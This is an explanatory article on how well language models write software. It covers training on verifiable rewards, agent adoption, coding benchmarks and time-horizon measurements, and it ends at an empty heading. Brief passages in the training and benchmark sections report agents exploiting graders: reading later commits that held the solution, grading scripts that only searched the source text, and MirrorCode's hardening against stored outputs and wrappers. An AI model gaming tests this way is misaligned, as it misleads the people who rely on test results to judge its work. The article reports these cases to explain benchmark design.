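# How well language models write software, and what this means for software engineers

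## How software gets made and how language models came to write it

Software engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining computer programs. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Because source code is text, language models can write it too, and they have written usable code since about 2021. At first they filled in single functions, the small named blocks of code that make up a program. By late 2026 the strongest models finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. How much this changes a software engineer's job depends on what the job consists of, and typing code is only part of it.

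### One feature, from idea to user

Take a company that sells concert tickets online. Customers keep writing in to ask whether they can pass a ticket on to a friend.

Someone first has to decide whether the company wants to offer ticket transfers at all, and in what form. They have to decide whether a transfer should cost money, whether a ticket can be transferred twice, and who gets the refund if the concert is cancelled. Good code can't make up for a wrong decision at this stage. Deciding what to build, for whom, and what to leave out is called product management.

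The next step is architecture, which means deciding which parts the program has, what data each part keeps, and how the parts depend on one another. To transfer a ticket, the company could overwrite the owner's name on the existing one, which is quick to build but destroys the record of who paid. Or it could cancel the old ticket and issue a new one, which keeps the history but requires changes to the payment system and the scanners at the door. Switching from one design to the other takes a lot of work once a hundred thousand tickets exist, so engineers tend to argue about these choices before they write any code.

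Then a developer writes the code. This is low-level programming, which means turning a settled design into instructions that run and finding the cause when they fail. Most testing happens here too. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and compares the result with the right answer. For this feature, one test might check that the system blocks the transfer of a ticket that has already been used.

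Teams keep their code in a repository, a project folder with its full history, usually on a site such as GitHub. The developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code, and saves progress there as commits, which are reversible sets of changes with short descriptions. When the feature works, the developer opens a pull request to submit the changes for code review, in which someone else checks them before they join the main code. The reviewer looks for mistakes in individual lines and considers whether the change fits the structure of the whole, so review involves both low-level programming and architecture. If the changes pass review, the team merges the branch into the main code. From time to time, the team packages the main code for users as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. The packaging is routine technical work, but deciding when to release and to which customers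 first is product management again.

Maintenance continues for as long as the product is in use. For example, a ticketing product might send notice of a concert's new date to a ticket's previous holder, or its email supplier might change its interface. Each repair is low-level programming, while keeping the code easy to change is architecture. A team that neglects architecture accumulates technical debt, meaning flaws in the codebase that make every later change slower or riskier.

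These kinds of work overlap. In a small firm, one person may do all of them in an afternoon, and a developer who picks a data format for a single function may be making an architectural decision without noticing.

### How a language model writes code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python files from 54 million public repositories, which came to 159 gigabytes after filtering. In one problem, the model is given the first line of a function called `incr_list`, a sentence asking for a list with every element increased by 1, and two worked examples. Codex continues with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which is correct.

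The model produces that line in small pieces called tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the text reaches a stopping point, such as the start of another function.

Because the model picks partly at random, the same request can give a different program each time. On `incr_list`, a single try by the largest Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.9. On a harder problem, writing a function to undo a scrambling of letters in groups of three, the probability was 0.005. A hundred independent tries at 0.005 give about a 39% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.995^100), which is useful only if there is a way to identify the working program.

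Code suits language models partly because programmers have published so much of it, and partly because running a program can show whether it is correct. No such check exists for a legal brief or a poem. Running a program is also a better check than comparing it with a reference solution, since many quite different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that, on a standard measure of text similarity, incorrect programs were often closer to the reference solution than correct ones were.

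### Training on tasks that a computer can check

A model trained to predict text learns to write code like the code it has seen, including the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model also attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Researchers call these rewards verifiable when the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes every unit test, rather than from human preferences. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out this usage.

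*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of training a model with hidden tests. The model receives a written task and a working copy of a codebase, but not the tests, and makes 32 attempts. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training method then compares each score with the average for that task. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt scores 0.75 above average and a failing one 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages the steps in each attempt. If all 32 pass, or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

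All this requires many training tasks with reliable tests, and GitHub can supply them. When a pull request fixes a reported problem, the report can serve as the assignment and the developer's fix as a reference solution, and the tests that came with the fix can grade the result. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. An AI agent built a grading script for each task, and the script had to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. Some scripts met this condition by searching the source text for the expected line without running the program, so the team added a detector to reject them. Some task descriptions were still ambiguous, and some tests did not match the descriptions.

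Ye and colleagues instead made tasks by cutting a feature out of a working project and asking the model to rebuild it. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 such tasks and tested it on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The training raised the model's pass rate from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which covers software repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work. Neither benchmark shared tasks with the training set. The trained model also explored the codebase more before acting and checked its work in more varied ways. Test quality mattered more than the number of tasks, as training on 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones.

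A pass/fail score is also narrow. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives careful debugging and lucky trial and error the same reward if both end in a pass. The paper's method has the model compare its own attempts and adds a small bonus for better conduct, which improved results on two mid-sized models. The tasks themselves leave a larger gap. In CodeMidas, the median reference solution is 142 lines long, and the model is told what to build. Training of this kind rewards low-level programming directly, but it rewards good architecture only when bad structure would make a test fail during the task, and it does not measure whether anyone wanted the feature.

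### Autocomplete, interactive agents, autonomous agents

Coding tools have come in three generations, to use the categories of Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code while a developer types. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used tool of this kind, was powered by a version of Codex. It appeared in 2021 and launched fully in June 2022. A developer at the ticket company types the function name `can_transfer` and writes in a comment that used tickets do not qualify. Copilot suggests the body of the function, and the developer accepts it, edits it or keeps typing. The developer still chooses which file to open and what to write next.

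Interactive agents spread from early 2025. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The loop is simple:

1. A controlling program, the harness, sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far.
2. It reads the model's reply for tool requests, such as "open this file" or "run the tests", or for a sign that the task is complete.
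3. It runs the tools, after asking the developer's permission for risky ones.
4. It adds the results to the record and returns to the first step.

When a test fails, the error message is added to the text the model uses to produce its next step. At the ticket company, the developer now writes "add ticket transfers, following the way refunds work," then watches the agent edit six files and makes architectural decisions along the way. When the agent starts to overwrite the owner's name, for example, the developer interrupts and tells it to issue a new ticket instead.

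An autonomous agent takes a task, works without supervision and returns a finished change. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. The developer assigns it an issue, an entry in the project's list of tasks, as they would to a colleague. In our example the issue reads "notices about rescheduled concerts go to the previous ticket holder". The agent starts a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. The developer does something else in the meantime, then reviews the result. In practice the two kinds of agent overlap, since tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's later product, also named Codex, work either way.

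### How many projects use agents

Agents often leave marks on finished code, which autocomplete does not, and Robbes and colleagues used those marks to estimate the adoption of agents across 128,018 GitHub projects. They excluded copies of other projects and required at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity, so the sample represents active, reasonably mature open-source software, not GitHub as a whole.

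They searched for four kinds of trace: instruction files that developers write for agents, such as CLAUDE.md; commits that list an agent as author or co-author; branch names that follow an agent's naming pattern; and labels on pull requests. On 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or mentioned them in the list of files to keep out of the repository. Another 12,951 had no such files but had agent commits. Together, these two groups made up 22.2% of the projects searched.

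The upper estimate, 28.7%, allows for hidden use. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also showed agent commits. If agent commits are as hard to see in projects without such files, the 12,951 are 61% of the true number, which would be about 21,220. Nobody can check that assumption, and the team calls the result very rough.

The search rarely flagged something by mistake: pairs of researchers checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests it had flagged, and found clear errors in 2% of the commits and almost none of the files or pull requests. Missed cases are a bigger concern, because one setting stops Claude Code from signing its commits, and some developers prefer to commit an agent's work under their own name. On the other hand, a project counts as an adopter even if somebody tried an agent once and gave up. Robbes and colleagues think the undercount is larger than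 the overcount. This seems right, because in a sample of 500 projects whose visible agent commits had dropped to zero, half kept adding or updating instructions for agents.

The same team's estimates of this share have kept rising, from 15–19% in mid-October 2025 (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026) to 32–38% by the end of May 2026 for the main study. Agent use is much more common in new projects than in old ones. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found traces of it in 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, and the same allowance for hidden use raises the estimate to 76%. Both figures are probably too high, because a project only months old reaches 100 commits more easily with an agent's help.

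Projects that adopt coding agents vary widely in how much they use them. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects with agent pull requests. Between May and July 2025, the median project had only one or two such pull requests, and typically a single person oversaw the agent's work. Use within projects has since grown. By April 2026, agents had visibly contributed to more than a fifth of commits in 20% of the older projects with agent files, and in 42% of the newer ones. Amplifying's online tracker, *Agent Trends* (2026), classified 32.5% of sampled public pull requests as agent work up to 27 September 2026. That figure is a share of pull requests, not projects, so a few very busy accounts can push it up.

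Agents also contribute different kinds of changes than people do. Robbes and colleagues classified 790 commits that Claude Code had co-written and found that 36% added features, 30% fixed bugs and 7% were chores such as updating build scripts. In an earlier study of human commits, Zeng and colleagues found that 17% added features, 27% fixed bugs and 31% were chores. Part of the gap exists because the projects that use agents are young and because simpler bots already handle many chores.

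## Tests with automatic grading: from single functions to whole programs

Commit counts show how many projects use agents, but not whether the agents' code works. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure that. A coding benchmark gives the model a set of tasks and runs its code against tests the model has not seen. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved. How clean the code is does not affect the score.

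### Single functions: HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval and Codex in the same 2021 paper. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems consists of the first line of a Python function, a description in words and usually a few worked examples. About eight hidden tests per problem check the model's code. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to most published exercises.

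Since a model picks its tokens partly at random, one try per problem gives a noisy score. HumanEval's measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries passes. To estimate it, researchers have the model write n programs for a problem, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program is broken.

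Suppose a model writes 10 versions of the ticket company's `can_transfer` function and 3 of them pass. If we pick one version at random, the chance that it is broken is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. If we pick five, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them contain only broken versions. The chance of picking only broken versions is therefore 21/252, or about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all problems.

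The formula 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 0.83, would be correct if the true success rate were known to be 0.3. When that rate is estimated from ten programs, the formula in effect allows the same broken program to be drawn more than once, so its results are too low on average.

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one try and about 70% with a hundred. The one-try score is closer to everyday use, since a developer may not have tests yet to pick out the working program. GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model from 2020, solved none of the problems. GPT-4 reached 67% in March 2023 and GPT-4o 90.2% in May 2024. By then HumanEval was saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that it was little use for comparing them.

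### Real bug reports: SWE-bench

A HumanEval problem fits on one screen and requires no knowledge of any other code. In October 2023, a Princeton-led team released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported issue with the pull request that resolved it. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

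OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the task django-11099, which involves Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's check on new usernames accepts a name that ends in a line break. The check uses the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is supposed to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols from the first character to the last. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break.

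The model receives the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the repair. A successful attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the repository for the username check and finds two versions of it in one file, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets.
2. It replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, in both versions.
3. It runs whatever tests the project already has and submits its patch, the set of edits it made.
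4. The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and has to pass now. For this issue, that means giving the check a name with a line break at the end and expecting a refusal. The second set passed before the patch and has to keep passing, so that a repair which locks out ordinary usernames fails.

A model could also leave the pattern unchanged and add a separate check for line breaks. This repair should pass too, because the tests run the code and do not compare it with the original repair.

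Many tasks were less well designed than this one. Some descriptions were too vague to determine what the tests required, and some tests passed or failed depending on the computer's setup. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% and its sister model Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the laboratories' own documents.

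### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark by then. Its engineers had asked at least six experienced developers to examine each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

The most common flaw was a test that only one particular implementation can pass. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that show the type of each value. The original developer's solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A solution without a function of that name fails before the first test runs. Other tests check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the pull request behind it fixed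 three, and the tests cover all of them.

Flaws like these lower scores, while contamination raises them, because the model has seen the answers during training. OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Other models checked how much the three revealed and whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task's wording, for some tasks. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

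The two problems also make each other worse. The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not memorized this detail would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about six percentage points of its score.

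The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Fable 5, at 95.0%, fails only about 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82. It probably remembers some of the answers, and some of the tasks were probably less impossible than the reviewers judged, since a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the conventions of the surrounding code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated a lower share of faulty tasks, 5–10%. Even on that estimate, a score of 95% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

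OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The company Scale AI had released it in September 2025, with longer tasks from public and private repositories. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. These counts are 27% and 34% of the public set, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

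Besides the faults already known from Verified, the reviewers found tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers counted this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agent review called broken. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct the total.

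OpenAI attributes the trouble to building the tasks from material that was not written as exam questions. Developers write issues and pull requests for colleagues who already know the project and can ask questions, and they write tests to confirm one specific change. Benchmarks can at least avoid contamination by using code that was never public. The best model on Real-SWE, which does this, solves 38.8% of the tasks, according to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

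### Working at the command line: Terminal-Bench

Developers spend much of their day on work around the code, such as installing libraries, configuring servers or finding out why a program will not build. Terminal-Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched in 2025, covers this kind of work. The agent gets an instruction in English and a sandboxed computer that it operates through typed commands. Tests then check the final state of the machine, such as whether the server responds or whether the right file exists with the right contents. The agent can use any method to reach that state, which avoids some of the problems with tests that require specific function names.

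At the start of 2026 the best agents solved less than 65% of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. By June, Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% on version 2.1, and Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored 83–84% in R&D World's table. Scores spread out again on version 4.0, which is much harder. OpenAI's own figures from September, reported by The Next Web (2026), were 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) already called version 4.0 saturated in late November, which is hard to reconcile with 57.9% unless scores jumped again within three months.

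### Rebuilding a whole program: MirrorCode

The repairs in SWE-bench Verified are small. In the part that one later study examined, the original developers had changed about 17 lines on average. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, instead has the model rebuild an entire existing program. The 25 target programs include data-compression tools, interpreters for small programming languages and software for analysing genetic data. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark's full launch in June.

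The model can run the original program any number of times, with any input, and read its documentation and some sample tests. It has no access to the source code or the internet. Its version must then produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from it. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

One target is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but did not fully solve the task, because they got one obscure command for editing dates wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

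The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers, who estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

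MirrorCode is also designed to prevent models from exploiting the grader, or passing without doing the task. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified had looked through the repository's history and found later commits that contained the solution. In MirrorCode, an agent could store the expected output for each sample test in a table and print it on request, but this would fail on the unseen tests. It could also write a wrapper that calls the original program, but this would fail because scoring takes place on a separate machine without that program. Epoch AI also instructed an agent to cheat by any means it could find, and no attempt succeeded against the current setup.

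Contamination is harder to rule out, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably trained on their code. Epoch AI checked how much of each program a model could reproduce from memory. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it can't account for most of the results.

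### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

So far, "solved" has meant that the tests pass. Open-source projects have a stricter standard, because a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) has to agree to merge the change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

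Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

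Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from better code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR also found that maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. When only the best model at each date is counted, the difference shrinks to about 4 points a year and is not statistically significant, so the finding is too weak to rely on.

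The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The study was lenient in one respect, since maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the finding that half the patches failed review is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But the gap arose because a patch can pass tests without being fit to merge, and that is still true.

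### Where the current models stand

Newer benchmarks are meant to close this gap. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the results from Anthropic's launch material, shown below with two indexes that combine several benchmarks.

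| Measure | Scores |
|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.8%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 69.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 65.5%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 61.2% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1: 70; GPT-6 Astra: 67 |
| Epoch AI software-engineering index | Claude Fable 5.1: 167; GPT-6 Astra: 164 |

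Anthropic chose the tests in the first two rows, and on FrontierCode the models ran at different effort levels, with Fable at its second-highest setting and Gemini at a medium one. More effort does not always raise scores, since Fable did worse at its maximum setting than one setting lower. Its average cost per task at the maximum was $44.70, compared with $6.72 at "high".

The third row comes from *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company that runs its own tests. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores no higher on this index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it left out key facts in its answers on one of the component tests.

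Epoch AI's index needs more explanation. Laboratories rarely report the same set of benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one can mean more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI fits a statistical model in which a score depends on the distance between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties and capabilities that best fit the available scores. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the software-engineering version, which keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from software benchmarks alone. On the general scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5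 (August 2025) is at 150.

Epoch AI's numbers put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind it on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). They do not support the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is the best for software engineering to date. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same pattern across most generations of Claude. The pattern also seems to have continued since GPT-6 Astra, as Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven specialist fields but still call it bad at software engineering. However, a three-point lead is small, and any faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index.

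### Low-level programming with a fixed goal

In all these benchmarks, someone has decided what the program should do before the model starts. HumanEval provides a description, SWE-bench an issue, and MirrorCode a finished program to imitate. The scores are therefore mainly evidence about low-level programming. MirrorCode tests a little more than that, because the model has to devise a structure for 16,000 lines of code. But any structure that gives the right output passes, even one that nobody could maintain.

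There is strong evidence that models have improved at low-level programming. In 2021 the best model failed most tasks that asked for a single function, and five years later a model rebuilt a toolkit of more than 40 commands with one error. Faulty tests and leaked answers make individual scores less reliable, but they can't explain a change of that size, particularly as MirrorCode's hidden tests and separate scoring rule out the simplest ways to fake a result.

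Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures and found an acceleration on three: Epoch AI's general index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizons. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of earlier models. Epoch AI notes that these measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

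The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a programming benchmark too, but progress on it has not accelerated. It gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI has barely a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it can't be sure the difference is real. If it is, a likely reason is that much of recent models' gain comes from running code, reading the error and trying again. An agent can do that easily in a project with thorough tests, but it gets much less feedback in a project with few tests, where its benchmark scores are a weaker guide to its performance.

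## How long a task models can finish

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro is useful for ranking models, but the head of a software team can't use it to decide which work to give them. METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to relate to a job because its unit is hours of human work. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

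### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, all scored by computer. The shortest 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning problems that take eight hours each. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script (a file of typed commands) takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

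The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they get the same instructions as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the first study and six in later ones. Reviewers look at suspicious runs in case the model exploited the grader.
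3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α for the same β, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

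The same formula explains why a model's 80% horizon is so much shorter. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task therefore has to be shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, that factor is about 5. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the curve then looks like this:

| Human time | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
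| Chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a team that wants an 80% success rate instead of 50% has to give the model much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly five times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. For GPT-5, the first estimates were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

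The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. Two numbers, α and β, determine the whole curve, so results on very long tasks also affect its estimates for short ones. METR's January 2026 note on limitations points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it mostly fails, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps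 less than the 50% success rate suggests.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if this continued, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR revised the task set in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The new total was 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for the same models moved, in some cases by a lot:

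| Model | Horizon, 170 tasks | Horizon, 228 tasks | 95% interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

Growth looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the change comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR also switched to different software for running the tests at the same time, which accounts for only a small part of the change.

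The revised set soon became too easy to measure the best models as well. On 14 January, METR's Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

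METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported how models did on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

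Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27). Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would now be about seven hours.

This calculation is rough, and it need not match METR's 3.6 months, which comes from a trend across many models. The two end points also come from different tasks. In the January revision, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% even though the model had not changed. If the 27 hours were off by that much in either direction, the true figure would be between 17 and 42 hours, and the doubling time between 3.7 and 4.9 months. The number of hours is quite uncertain, but even a doubling time of 4.9 months is clearly shorter than seven months.

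If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. It is hard to judge from past data whether this pace will hold. A reanalysis titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the 228-task results. All four fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

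### Work that is hard to score

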